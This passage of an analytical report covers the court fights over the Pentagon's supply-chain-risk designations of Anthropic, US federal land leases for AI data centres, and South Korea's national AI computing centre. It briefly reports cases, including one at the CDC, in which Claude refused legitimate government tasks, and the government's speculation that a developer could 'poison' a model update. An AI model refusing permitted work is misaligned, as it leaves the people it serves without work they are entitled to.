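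Under either statute, the official must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Lawyers had little experience with these powers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* notes that the government had never publicly designated a company under section 3252.

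A supplier contesting a section 4713 exclusion must petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which reviews the decision directly, without a trial. Section 3252 has no special court, so Anthropic brought an ordinary suit in San Francisco against the government's action. It filed both the petition and the suit on 9 March. Neither case went through the usual forums for bid protests, the GAO and the Court of Federal Claims.

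### The California rulings

On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction against the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. Her order restored the situation that existed on 27 February before any of the three measures. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the order.

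On 27 August the judge gave summary judgment, a final decision without a trial, on most of Anthropic's claims. She held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in months of negotiation, which is close to the opposite of sabotage. She thought that if a stubborn negotiating position could make a supplier an "adversary", the statute would hardly limit the Secretary.

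The government's account of the technical risk had also changed. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model does not change and that the company cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To make changes, it must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers of information technology could try to put something harmful into an update, so this risk did not distinguish Anthropic from other suppliers.

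The judge's conclusion about testing depends on the case record. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change, so she did not have to decide how reliable such tests are. With better evidence about the tests, officials in a later case might persuade a judge that a particular developer's updates were dangerous, but under section 3252 they would still have to show a risk of hostile conduct.

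Lin also found serious procedural faults. Hegseth had written that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contained no evidence that anyone had considered such measures, and he did not discuss them in his six letters to congressional committees. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the negotiator, wrote it instead, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

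She took this as evidence of pretext and held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also held that it had violated due process by barring the company from federal work without first giving it a hearing. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military suppliers from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some claims against agencies that had made no final decision.

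Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who plans around a model needs to know in advance that it will do the task. This uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not show that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, the risk that section 3252 required.

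### How training became manipulation

The D.C. Circuit (2026) had already declined, on 8 April, to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court decided this after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

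The D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic's supply chain designation was lawful, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" the design or operation of a covered article so as to "deny" or disrupt its function. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because it controls how the model works and denies users those functions.

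The majority accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but thought the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Katsas regarded manipulation as a "certainty" rather than merely a risk, because the company restricts Claude deliberately.

Anthropic argued here too that it had no remote kill switch. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government gave up its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could not keep using a model "trapped in amber", so it would depend on Anthropic's choices each time it adopted a new version.

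The majority also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests. One incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention arose because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of a government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident supports the majority's point that training can block a legitimate government task, but its quick resolution suggests that a less intrusive remedy sometimes works.

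In considering whether such a remedy was needed, Katsas let Hegseth make a "clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude. He was sceptical that the label itself had hurt Anthropic, whose valuation had reportedly passed 900 billion dollars. He found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic received the Pentagon's reasons on 19 March, answered them and lost again on 3 June. It is doubtful that this shows an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because Hegseth reconsidered the designation himself after announcing in February that his decision was final.

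Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company through years of that advocacy. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The judges were reviewing different decisions, and Lin's case also covered the president's order and Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, both openly hostile to the company. But the two designations were signed on the same day, and it is hard to see how one could be retaliation and the other an ordinary contract dispute.

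### Henderson's dissent

Henderson interpreted "otherwise manipulate" based on the verbs before it. A general phrase at the end of a list normally covers things of the same kind as the rest, and this list includes sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions. She concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive or deceptive manipulation, which would not include a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that the next AI supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

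Her strongest argument rests on the word "maliciously". If every deliberate change to a product's function were manipulation, malicious changes would already be covered, and Congress would have had no reason to mention malice. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252 but chose "any person" and "manipulate" seven years later. The federal definition of information technology also uses "manipulation" in a neutral sense, for one of the things a computer does with data.

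The change from "adversary" to "any person" supports the majority less than it seems to. It shows that an American company can pose the risk, which Henderson's reading also allows, but it does not show that a company can do so by acting openly. The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" matters more, because "manipulate" can describe harmless conduct. A court could reasonably adopt either reading.

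Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of section 3252, so the two rulings are consistent about the statutes. An open restriction on a model can be a supply-chain risk under section 4713 without being one under section 3252. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech and due process.

### What the label added to a contract dispute

Before the designations, the disagreement was about licence terms. An agency that cannot agree on terms with a seller normally buys from someone else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and both courts accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop buying from Anthropic.

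The dispute involved two kinds of restriction, Anthropic's usage policy and Claude's training. For defence work, the usage policy was purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or see how the military used Claude. Training shapes what the model will do whatever the contract allows. The D.C. majority relied on training to satisfy the definition of supply-chain risk, and explained Hegseth's action by Anthropic's refusal to change the contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reason for linking the two, that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to prevent uses that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary.

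This made a design choice a ground for exclusion. If the Pentagon had only ended its agreement, Anthropic would have lost one customer. Under section 4713, other companies also had to stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A software firm that uses Claude to write code for a military supply system and advertisements for its consumer products has to stop the first use but may continue the second. It is unclear whether the firm could run its payroll with a tool that contains Claude, because the standard clause bans use "as part of the performance of the contract". According to National Law Review, some contractors are likely to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

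Hegseth's February announcement would have ended all three uses, but Section 3252 alone would probably have ended none of them, because a routine supply system is not normally a national security system.

The government had a practical reason to want the wider power, because much of the military's access to Claude came through other firms' products and cancelling its own agreement would not have removed the model. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum had not raised this problem and that ordinary rules already limit subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. But to use those rules, the Pentagon would first have had to bar Anthropic through a process that gave the company more protection.

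The majority's reading could reach well beyond AI. National Law Review gives the example of a subscription software firm that can cut off customers who do not pay, which "denies" them the product. A firm that sends out updates could be said to manipulate its application. CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

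An agency would still have to find that excluding such a firm was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. These conditions should protect most software companies, since few officials would consider an unpaid bill a security threat. They protect AI developers less well, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, which the majority calls manipulation. Whether one of them is excluded therefore depends mainly on the Secretary's judgement, which the majority reviewed lightly.

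Accepting an "all lawful uses" clause can reduce a developer's risk but may not remove it. In the California case, the government said it feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation simply by signing. If so, a developer that accepts the clause could still be excluded because of how it trains its models.

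### What the rulings bind and what comes next

Lin's judgment set aside the section 3252 designation and barred the agencies she found at fault from carrying out the president's order. It does not require those agencies to buy from Anthropic, and they may end their agreements with the company for lawful reasons. Because it is a trial court decision, it does not bind other judges. Lin had no power over the section 4713 designation, so her injunction never restored Claude to the Pentagon's supply chain.

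The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the section 4713 designation in force and binds later three-judge panels of that court. Because no other court of appeals hears these petitions, the ruling's reading of "manipulate" applies to any supplier that an agency excludes under section 4713, wherever the supplier is based. The designation covers only the Pentagon's procurement, so the ruling does not ban Claude from the whole government. Contractors come under the ban through clauses in their contracts, not through a direct order in the ruling, and National Law Review advises them to treat the ban as an active requirement.

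A civilian agency may still buy Claude while the Pentagon excludes it. But another agency head could make a separate finding under section 4713, and the September ruling would make that finding easier to defend.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also objects that it received no advance notice, and that the panel departed from the court's own due process decisions and overlooked evidence of retaliation. One of those decisions, issued in August, concerned Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that the government must normally give notice and disclose its unclassified evidence before applying such a label.

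The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a ruling that defines the risk for every supplier of federal information technology. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

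If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the designation will stay in force unless the judges also suspend it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. National Law Review reported in October that there had been no further action in the California case since Lin made her injunction permanent. The government's earlier appeal against the March injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

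## AI data centres on US federal land

The US government also supports AI computing without buying it, by leasing federal land to companies that build data centres at their own expense. Under US law, such a lease is generally not a procurement contract, so a company that loses the competition for a site has few of the rights of a company that loses a bid for a government software contract.

### The Energy Department's sites

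The Department of Energy owns large tracts around its laboratories and former nuclear weapons plants, some of which already have strong power lines and water supplies. In April 2025 it identified 16 sites that might suit AI data centres and later chose four to begin with: the Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. It invited proposals for all four between early September and the end of October, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*.

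The department offered little besides land. In Idaho, developers could apply for parts of a site of up to 100,000 acres. Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects* notes that they would get no access to the laboratory's electricity network, its water rights or a fibre connection. They would have to buy water rights on the open market. The department expected to choose several Idaho projects by mid-December 2025.

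The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which covers about 245 acres at Oak Ridge, sets out the terms most fully. It relies on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets the department lease its land to private parties. The department expected developers to spend six to eighteen months on permits and finance, one to two years on construction and at least ten years operating the data centre. The project had to be viable without government money, apart from a possible federal loan.

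The department scored the Oak Ridge proposals much as a landlord would. It gave the most weight to the return to the government and the developer's finances, then to the developer's experience, and the least to the project description and the plan for carrying it out. A ministry buying computing power would normally rank the technical plan near the top.

Oak Ridge has no developer. In August 2026, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had received proposals but turned them down for the time being. It wanted to concentrate on signing leases at Paducah and at a fifth site, Portsmouth in Ohio, where it had announced a project in March.

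The US Department of Energy has chosen the investment firm Brookfield to develop and run the data centre at Paducah, and NextEra Energy to build and own its power supply. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a campus of 1.8 gigawatts, which is 360 times the 5-megawatt threshold at which India counts a data centre as infrastructure. Private investors are to pay the full cost, which is more than 100 billion dollars. Brookfield estimates that 30 percent will go on construction and power and the rest on servers, chips and other equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026). If a government bought the campus under a law that classifies mixed contracts by value, the contract would count as a purchase of goods, because equipment makes up most of the cost.

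In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the engineering contractor Amentum for an AI data centre project at Savannah River. The selection gives Amentum only the right to negotiate a lease, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.

### Army and Air Force bases

The armed services use a different statute, section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code, which allows them to lease land they do not currently need but want to keep. The tenant must pay at least the market value of the lease, in cash or in kind. A lease may normally last no more than five years, and the service may revoke it at any time, but the secretary of the service can waive either condition to promote national defence or the public interest.

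The Army has conditionally chosen two developers under this statute. The investment firm Carlyle is to build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and CyrusOne, a data-centre company owned by funds of KKR and BlackRock, on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, the choices opened a period of exclusive negotiation. The companies are to finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the data centres.

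In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, though TechRadar's *The US Army will host commercial data centers on 'underutilized' land* had already reported that it was close to confirming two of them, Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reports that the leases would run for 25 years, with a possible extension, and that proposals are due by 18 January 2027. The Army will consider proposals for a power plant alone, but not for a data centre alone. Udinmwen's *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (2026) reports that developers must also be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The Air Force made a similar offer at five of its bases in October 2025.

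| Site | Developer | Planned size | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW data centre, 2 GW of gas power, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Lease not yet signed in August 2026; completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River | Amentum | 1 GW data centre, about 2 GW of power, from gas and later nuclear | Lease negotiations since July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge | None | About 245 acres | Proposals turned down for now |
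| Fort Bliss | Carlyle | About 1,384 acres | First operations projected for the 2027 fiscal year |
| Dugway | CyrusOne | About 1,201 acres | First operations projected for the 2029 fiscal year |

The capacity figures are plans. Fort Bliss has until the 2027 fiscal year ends on 30 September 2027 to meet the Army's projection.

### Why a lease is not a purchase

Procurement law governs what the government acquires, whereas leasing out federal land gives others the use of government property in return for rent. The Energy Department drew this distinction at Oak Ridge, where its request for proposals described "a real estate transaction" outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

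The GAO, which hears most bid protests, takes the same view. Congress gave it power to hear protests about the "procurement of property or services", and the GAO has held since the 1980s that leases of federal land are generally not procurements. A tenant usually takes on some duties, but these do not turn the lease into a purchase if they are secondary to its main purpose. The Oak Ridge tenant, for example, would have to put up a fence if the department wanted one, but that would not make the lease a purchase of fencing.

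A developer that loses out on a lease has much less protection than a losing bidder for a procurement contract. The statute requiring full and open competition for federal contracts does not apply. The GAO will normally dismiss a protest, so no automatic stay holds up the lease. At Oak Ridge, the department reserved the right to narrow the field without telling the developers it had dropped, and it would not explain to a developer why it had rejected a proposal as incomplete. By contrast, an unsuccessful bidder for a procurement contract can often insist on a debriefing.

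A developer that loses a bid to lease federal land still has one route to court. In *Resource Conservation Group v. United States* (2010), a company challenged a Navy offer to lease out land. The Federal Circuit held that the modern bid-protest statute covers only "the process of acquiring property or services", which the Navy was not doing. Crowell & Moring's *CFC Has Jurisdiction Over "Nonprocurement" Protests* (2010) explains that the company could still sue under an older rule. When the government invites offers, it implicitly promises to consider them fairly and honestly, and the Court of Federal Claims can enforce that promise. According to FindLaw's *Ruling on Jurisdictional Issue in Bid Protest Action Against the US* (2010), the company was asking for the cost of preparing its bid. Recovering that cost would be little help to a developer that wanted a site for a 100-billion-dollar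 campus.

### When a lease becomes a mixed transaction

The GAO will hear protests about a lease if the government also buys something as part of the deal. It calls such a deal a "mixed transaction". In *Open Spirit, LLC* (2014), the GAO agreed to hear a protest about a Navy lease because the Navy would also receive services of more than minimal value, though it then rejected the protest.

The benefit can be intangible, rather than goods or a measurable service. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO reaffirms protest jurisdiction over mixed transaction leases but questions remain* (2014) describes one category in which the agency receives a direct but intangible benefit that helps it carry out its mission. The leading example is NASA's offer to lease a launch pad, which Blue Origin protested in 2013. GAO found that NASA would receive both tangible and intangible benefits and was in effect conducting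 a procurement. Blue Origin lost on the merits, and SpaceX got the lease.

An arrangement can count as a purchase of services even if the government pays nothing. In GAO's *Armed Forces Hospitality, LLC* (2009), the Army had arranged for a private firm to provide lodging for travelling soldiers at no cost to the Army. The GAO treated this as a purchase because the Army benefited from the services.

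Suppose the market rent for a site is 4 million dollars a year. If the developer pays 4 million in cash, the deal is a plain lease. If it pays 3 million in cash and gives a government laboratory computing time worth 1 million, the laboratory is receiving a service, so a rival could probably protest the deal. The Oak Ridge request allowed developers to provide computing time either as part of the rent, where the law permits payment in kind, or under a separate contract. With a separate contract, procurement law would cover the computing time but not the lease.

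Federal loans give developers another reason to pay rent in cash. The Energy Department can lend up to 80 percent of the eligible cost of an energy project, including some that serve data centres. Congress has barred these loans for projects that receive certain other federal support, but it exempts projects on federal land whose tenants pay the full market rent "exclusively in cash". A developer that offers time on its chips instead of cash rent might therefore expose its lease to protests and lose its loan.

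Some of the government's own statements would help a protester. One aim of the Oak Ridge request was to find opportunities to support the laboratory's computing needs from as early as October 2028, and the Department of Energy said it might favour projects that gave the site access to computing. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* called the offer "more than a ground lease". But the request stated that the department had no obligation to buy anything. The GAO would probably give more weight to the developer's obligations than to the department's hopes, and on that basis Oak Ridge looks like a lease.

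The Army's November offer is more vulnerable to a protest, mainly because of emergency power rather than computing. A base that is guaranteed two weeks of emergency power is getting something that the Army would otherwise have to buy and that directly serves its mission. The Army could argue that backup power is a condition of using the land, like a requirement to build a fence, but that is hard to accept when the developer could have to power a whole base. TechRadar also reported that the Army would gain access to computing power in return for its land, which would strengthen a protest if the leases provide for it.

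If the GAO accepted a protest, the automatic stay would normally keep the Army from signing. A developer that objects to the terms of the offer has to protest before proposals close on 18 January.

### Supercomputers that the vendor pays for

The national laboratories have begun to obtain AI computers through partnerships that fall between a lease and a purchase. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced that AMD, working with Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Oracle, would install Lux at Oak Ridge. A day later it announced a partnership with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory. The first two machines planned there were Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia chips (about four times as many as Europe's JUPITER), and Equinox, with 10,000.

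The department said it would host Lux, while the companies would supply the computer and pay the capital cost, and both sides would share the computing time. It described Solstice as a public-private partnership with industry investment. The laboratory in effect provides space, power and expertise in exchange for its share of the computing time.

AMD's agreement also included Discovery, the successor to Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer. The laboratory had put Discovery out to tender in 2024, as usual, with delivery due in 2028. The department announced Lux and Solstice as partnerships, without such a public tender.

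The argument against choosing partners this way is that they gain more than computing time. They get space with a large power supply, which is scarce, and a laboratory whose scientists have written software for one company's chips has a reason to prefer that company in the next tender. Rivals also had no chance to offer the government a larger share of the machine. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, justified the partnerships by the need to win the AI race, and speed is the strongest argument for them. Lux was supposed to be running within about six months, while Discovery would take about four years from tender to delivery.

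Part of that gap is unrelated to competition, because Discovery depends on chips that AMD had not yet released. The department's land offers also suggest that competition need not take years. It chose developers for Paducah nine months after inviting offers, and for Savannah River after ten. Ten months is still a substantial delay for a machine that is out of date in five years, but a short contest among the few companies able to supply 100,000 chips could have taken much less time.

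Rivals would have trouble challenging the partnerships. If the department itself had arranged for a company to provide computing time, the Army lodging case suggests that the GAO could treat the deal as a purchase even though no money changed hands. But private contractors run both laboratories for the department, and the GAO does not normally hear protests about what such contractors buy, so a rival would first have to show that the department was the real buyer.

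### Compared with build-operate-transfer

Under a BOT contract, the state expects to receive a working facility at the end of the term. Under the Oak Ridge terms, the department has no duty to take over the facility. The tenant must demolish what it built and restore the land to its earlier condition, unless the department chooses to keep some or all of the buildings, for which it pays nothing. The tenant must also post a bond to cover the cost of demolition, although on one of the two Oak Ridge areas it could wait to post it until the lease had almost five years left.

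The option covers "structures or improvements", which would probably not include servers that the tenant can unplug and take away. If the estimate for Paducah is typical, servers make up most of the investment. A BOT contract can require the operator to hand over working equipment and train the state's staff, as BCA, the contractor in the Philippine passport case, agreed to do. A government that wants a functioning AI data centre in 25 years would have to write this duty into its lease and would probably receive less rent.

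In the laboratory partnerships, by contrast, the public side can use the machine during its useful life, which matters more than owning it afterwards. What happens to the hardware after that depends on the agreement.

In a BOT project, the state also usually wants the public to be served, and may regulate fees or profits. As landlord at Oak Ridge, the federal government would have had no say over the price of computing time and no right to any of it. In return, the government bears none of the risk of too few customers, unless it has lent the developer money. In July, Brookfield was still discussing who would use the Paducah campus.

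As landlord, the government keeps considerable control over the site. At Oak Ridge, the tenant could not sublet or transfer the lease without the department's approval, and officials could enter the property at reasonable times. Only majority American-owned companies could apply. The department would continue to review security and foreign influence throughout the lease, and could end the lease if it found a serious risk that the tenant could not reduce. A tenant could not appeal the department's decision in a foreign-influence review.

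Environmental law still applies, because signing a lease is a federal decision. At Oak Ridge the department had to complete an environmental review before the lease took full effect. One of the two areas is partly a national historical park, on the site of a mile-long uranium plant from the Second World War. A new building there would probably have had to convey the scale of the old one. In Idaho, however, the department said it would liberally use "categorical exclusions", which exempt whole classes of projects from detailed review. Residents can ask a federal district court to halt a project over a faulty review, which they could not do in a Philippine trial court against a data centre under a BOT contract. But since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, American judges have had to defer heavily to agencies on such reviews.

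States have some influence through electricity regulation. Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the power agreement for Paducah. WTOP News reports that a new local group there has raised questions about the plans. The department remains responsible for cleaning up the old plant and expects to finish in 2065, 34 years after the data centre is due to open.

Congress has less control over these projects than over a purchase, because they are privately funded and it has no annual budget request to refuse. The military services must report large leases to the armed services committees. The Energy Department warned the Oak Ridge applicants that it might share their financial information with congressional committees on request.

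## South Korea's national AI computing centre and the terms of transfer

South Korea's government decided to take shares in a company that would raise the money for a national AI computing centre, build it and run it for universities, start-ups and businesses. Nobody bid on the first terms, which gave the state a majority stake and required its private partners to buy back the state's shares if the company closed. Construction began in August 2026 under revised terms that give the state 29 percent of the shares.

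### Terms that attracted no bidders

The Ministry of Science and ICT presented the project to investors on 7 February 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond China DeepSeek... AI Computing Center to Open in 2027* (2025), the state and its private partners were each to invest 200 billion won over six years, and the private side would hold 49 percent of the joint company. The company could borrow from the state-owned Korea Development Bank for up to 15 years at rates close to those the government pays. The total budget was about 2.5 trillion won.

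The first call closed on 30 May without an application, although Naver, Kakao and the three mobile carriers had attended the briefing (The Asia Business Daily, *First Public Call for AI Computing Center Draws Zero Applications*). The ministry reopened the call on 2 June on the same terms and by 13 June again had no bids (The Asia Business Daily, *National AI Computing Center Sees Zero Bids Twice in a Row*).

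Companies objected most to a buyback clause, or put option, which would have required the private shareholders to buy the state's shares, with interest, if the joint company was wound up. BizHankook's *The Decisive Reason Why No One Bid* describes a wider duty to buy the shares if the state demanded it. The clause would have left almost all the risk with the private shareholders, although the state would have held most of the votes. If the state had invested its 200 billion won at the outset, at 3 percent annual interest, and the company had failed after six years with nothing left, the private partners would have lost their own 200 billion won and owed the state about 239 billion more.

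Other terms added to the burden. Because the state would hold a majority, the government could have designated the company a public institution, and firms feared losing control of a business they had paid for. Half of the centre's AI chips had to be Korean by 2030, although many developers have built their software around Nvidia's. One industry insider also complained to The Asia Business Daily about joint guarantees and liability for damages in a project with little prospect of profit. The presidential election of 3 June 2025 may also have played a part, because some firms reportedly preferred to wait for the new government's AI policy.

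Firms mostly gave these reasons anonymously, so they are hard to rank. The changes the ministry then made are better evidence of what it had heard. It published a third call on 8 September 2025, and The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Computing Center Reopened for Bids with Government Stake Below 30%* sets out the terms.

| | First and second calls | Third call |
|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 51 percent | Under 30 percent |
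| Buyback of public shares | Private partners pay, with interest | None |
| Korean AI chips | 50 percent by 2030 | Bidders propose their own plan |
| Tax credit for the investment | 1 to 10 percent | 15 to 25 percent |
| Bids | None | One |

The ministry also let the operator decide prices and services, and promised to give the centre priority in its own AI projects, which would bring in some early customers. The lower public stake, 29 percent, ruled out public-institution status. It was probably set at that level because Korean law uses 30 percent as one of the thresholds for that status.

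The ministry changed everything at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The market had also changed. At the groundbreaking, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon recalled that people had worried about the low profitability of AI data centres when the ministry first announced the project, and said the mood had since reversed completely, according to 한 (2026), in *AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. Only one consortium bid, despite the change he described.

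### The winning consortium and what it agreed to

Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, leads the consortium. Its partners are Naver Cloud, Samsung C&T, Kakao, Samsung Electronics, KT, the software firm Clush, the provincial government and the developer of the site. They signed an implementation agreement and a shareholders' agreement with the ministry in May 2026, as The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung SDS Consortium Finalized as Operator for National AI Computing Center Project* reports. Public investors put in 116 billion won and private investors 284 billion, and the joint company has to raise the rest of the 2.5 trillion.

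Samsung SDS holds 30 percent of the shares, one point more than the state. Kim (2026) argues in *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* that the first terms gave firms an operator's obligations without an operator's authority, and that the revised terms made the centre possible to finance by moving authority to the firms that carry the risk. The state's protection now depends on contract clauses that the government has not published in full, so outsiders cannot tell how many directors the state appoints, which decisions need its consent, whether new share issues can dilute its stake or how much computing the company must keep for public users.

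Kim also points to conflicts of interest. Samsung C&T is a builder, KT a telecoms company and Samsung Electronics a chip maker, so the owners may also become the company's suppliers. With only one bidder, the ministry could check the offer against its own requirements but could not compare different proposals for handling such contracts.

### The site and the chips

The centre is being built in Solaseado, a planned city in Haenam, near the south-western tip of the Korean mainland. Herald Business' *National AI computing center to break ground in Haenam on Monday* describes a two-storey complex on about 49,000 square metres, with 40 megawatts of power at first and another 40 later. The Korea Times' *Breaking ground for National AI Computing Center* (2026) confirms the cost of 2.5 trillion won (1.75 billion dollars) and the plan for 15,000 AI chips by 2028.

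Officials told reporters after the ceremony that 15,000 GPUs was a target from the original plan and that the final number would depend on demand, according to Money Today's *B200 and 15,000 GPUs also flexible* (2026). The consortium had based its proposal on Nvidia's B200, but the ministry now wants the most suitable chip on sale when the company orders. Some reports give 50,000 GPUs by 2030 as the centre's own goal. Money Today gives it as the national total, which is more plausible because 50,000 chips sharing 80 megawatts at the centre would have 1.6 kilowatts each, cooling included, compared with 2.7 kilowatts each in the first phase.

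Prices may also force a change. The South Korean government has separately paid cloud companies to buy and run GPUs. Kim puts the 2025 programme at 1.46 trillion won for 13,136 GPUs and the 2026 one at about 2.08 trillion for 9,704. That is 111 million won per GPU in 2025 and 214 million in 2026, probably including servers and networking. At the 2025 price, 15,000 GPUs would cost 1.7 trillion won, about two-thirds of the centre's budget. At the 2026 price they would cost 3.2 trillion, more than the whole budget, even before construction costs.

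The building work was about 3 percent complete in late November 2026, according to a regional councillor in Pressian's *강광석 전남광주시의원 "미국 국민의 데이터센터 거부, 타산지석 삼아야"*. Samsung SDS told investors in October that it would offer an early service from April 2027, using part of its existing data centre in Dongtan, and that the Haenam centre would be complete in 2028 (이, 2026, *삼성SDS "내년 3월 베라 루빈 GPU 서비스, 아시아 첫 사례 될 것"*).

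### What a transferred data centre is worth

The announced terms give the South Korean state shares in a company, but no right to take over the building or the chips. Another state might prefer a build-operate-transfer (BOT) contract and expect to own a working centre at the end. The centre's value at transfer would depend mostly on how quickly the chips lose theirs.

In a hypothetical centre costing 1 billion dollars, 600 million goes on chips that last 5 years and 400 million on a building and power supply that last 25. These assets lose value evenly, and the operator replaces the chips at the same price when they wear out. Over 15 years, the operator buys three sets of chips for 1.8 billion dollars and spends 2.2 billion in total. If it then transfers the centre to the state, the chips are worn out and the building and power supply have 10 years left. The state receives assets worth 160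 million dollars, about 7 percent of what the operator spent.

If the term is 12 years, the operator has also spent 2.2 billion dollars, but at transfer the third set of chips is only two years old and still worth 360 million. With the building, worth 208 million, the state receives 568 million, more than three times as much as under the longer contract.

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary. In April 2026 South Korea's National Growth Fund, a state investment fund, approved a five-year loan for Naver to expand a data centre and buy GPU servers (최, 2026, *AI데이터센터, 10월부터 정책금융 '별도 품목' 분리⋯냉각·전력설비도 포함*). The lender presumably expects the servers to earn money for at least that long. American technology companies use similar periods in their accounts. At the start of 2025 Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta raised that of most of its servers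 to five and a half. Later that year the investor Michael Burry argued that such periods are too long for chips with a product cycle of two or three years.

| Chip life | Spent by year 12 | Value left in year 12 | Spent by year 15 | Value left in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $2.8 billion | $208 million | $3.4 billion | $160 million |
| 5 years | $2.2 billion | $568 million | $2.2 billion | $160 million |
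| 5.5 years | $2.2 billion | $699 million | $2.2 billion | $324 million |
| 6 years | $1.6 billion | $208 million | $2.2 billion | $460 million |

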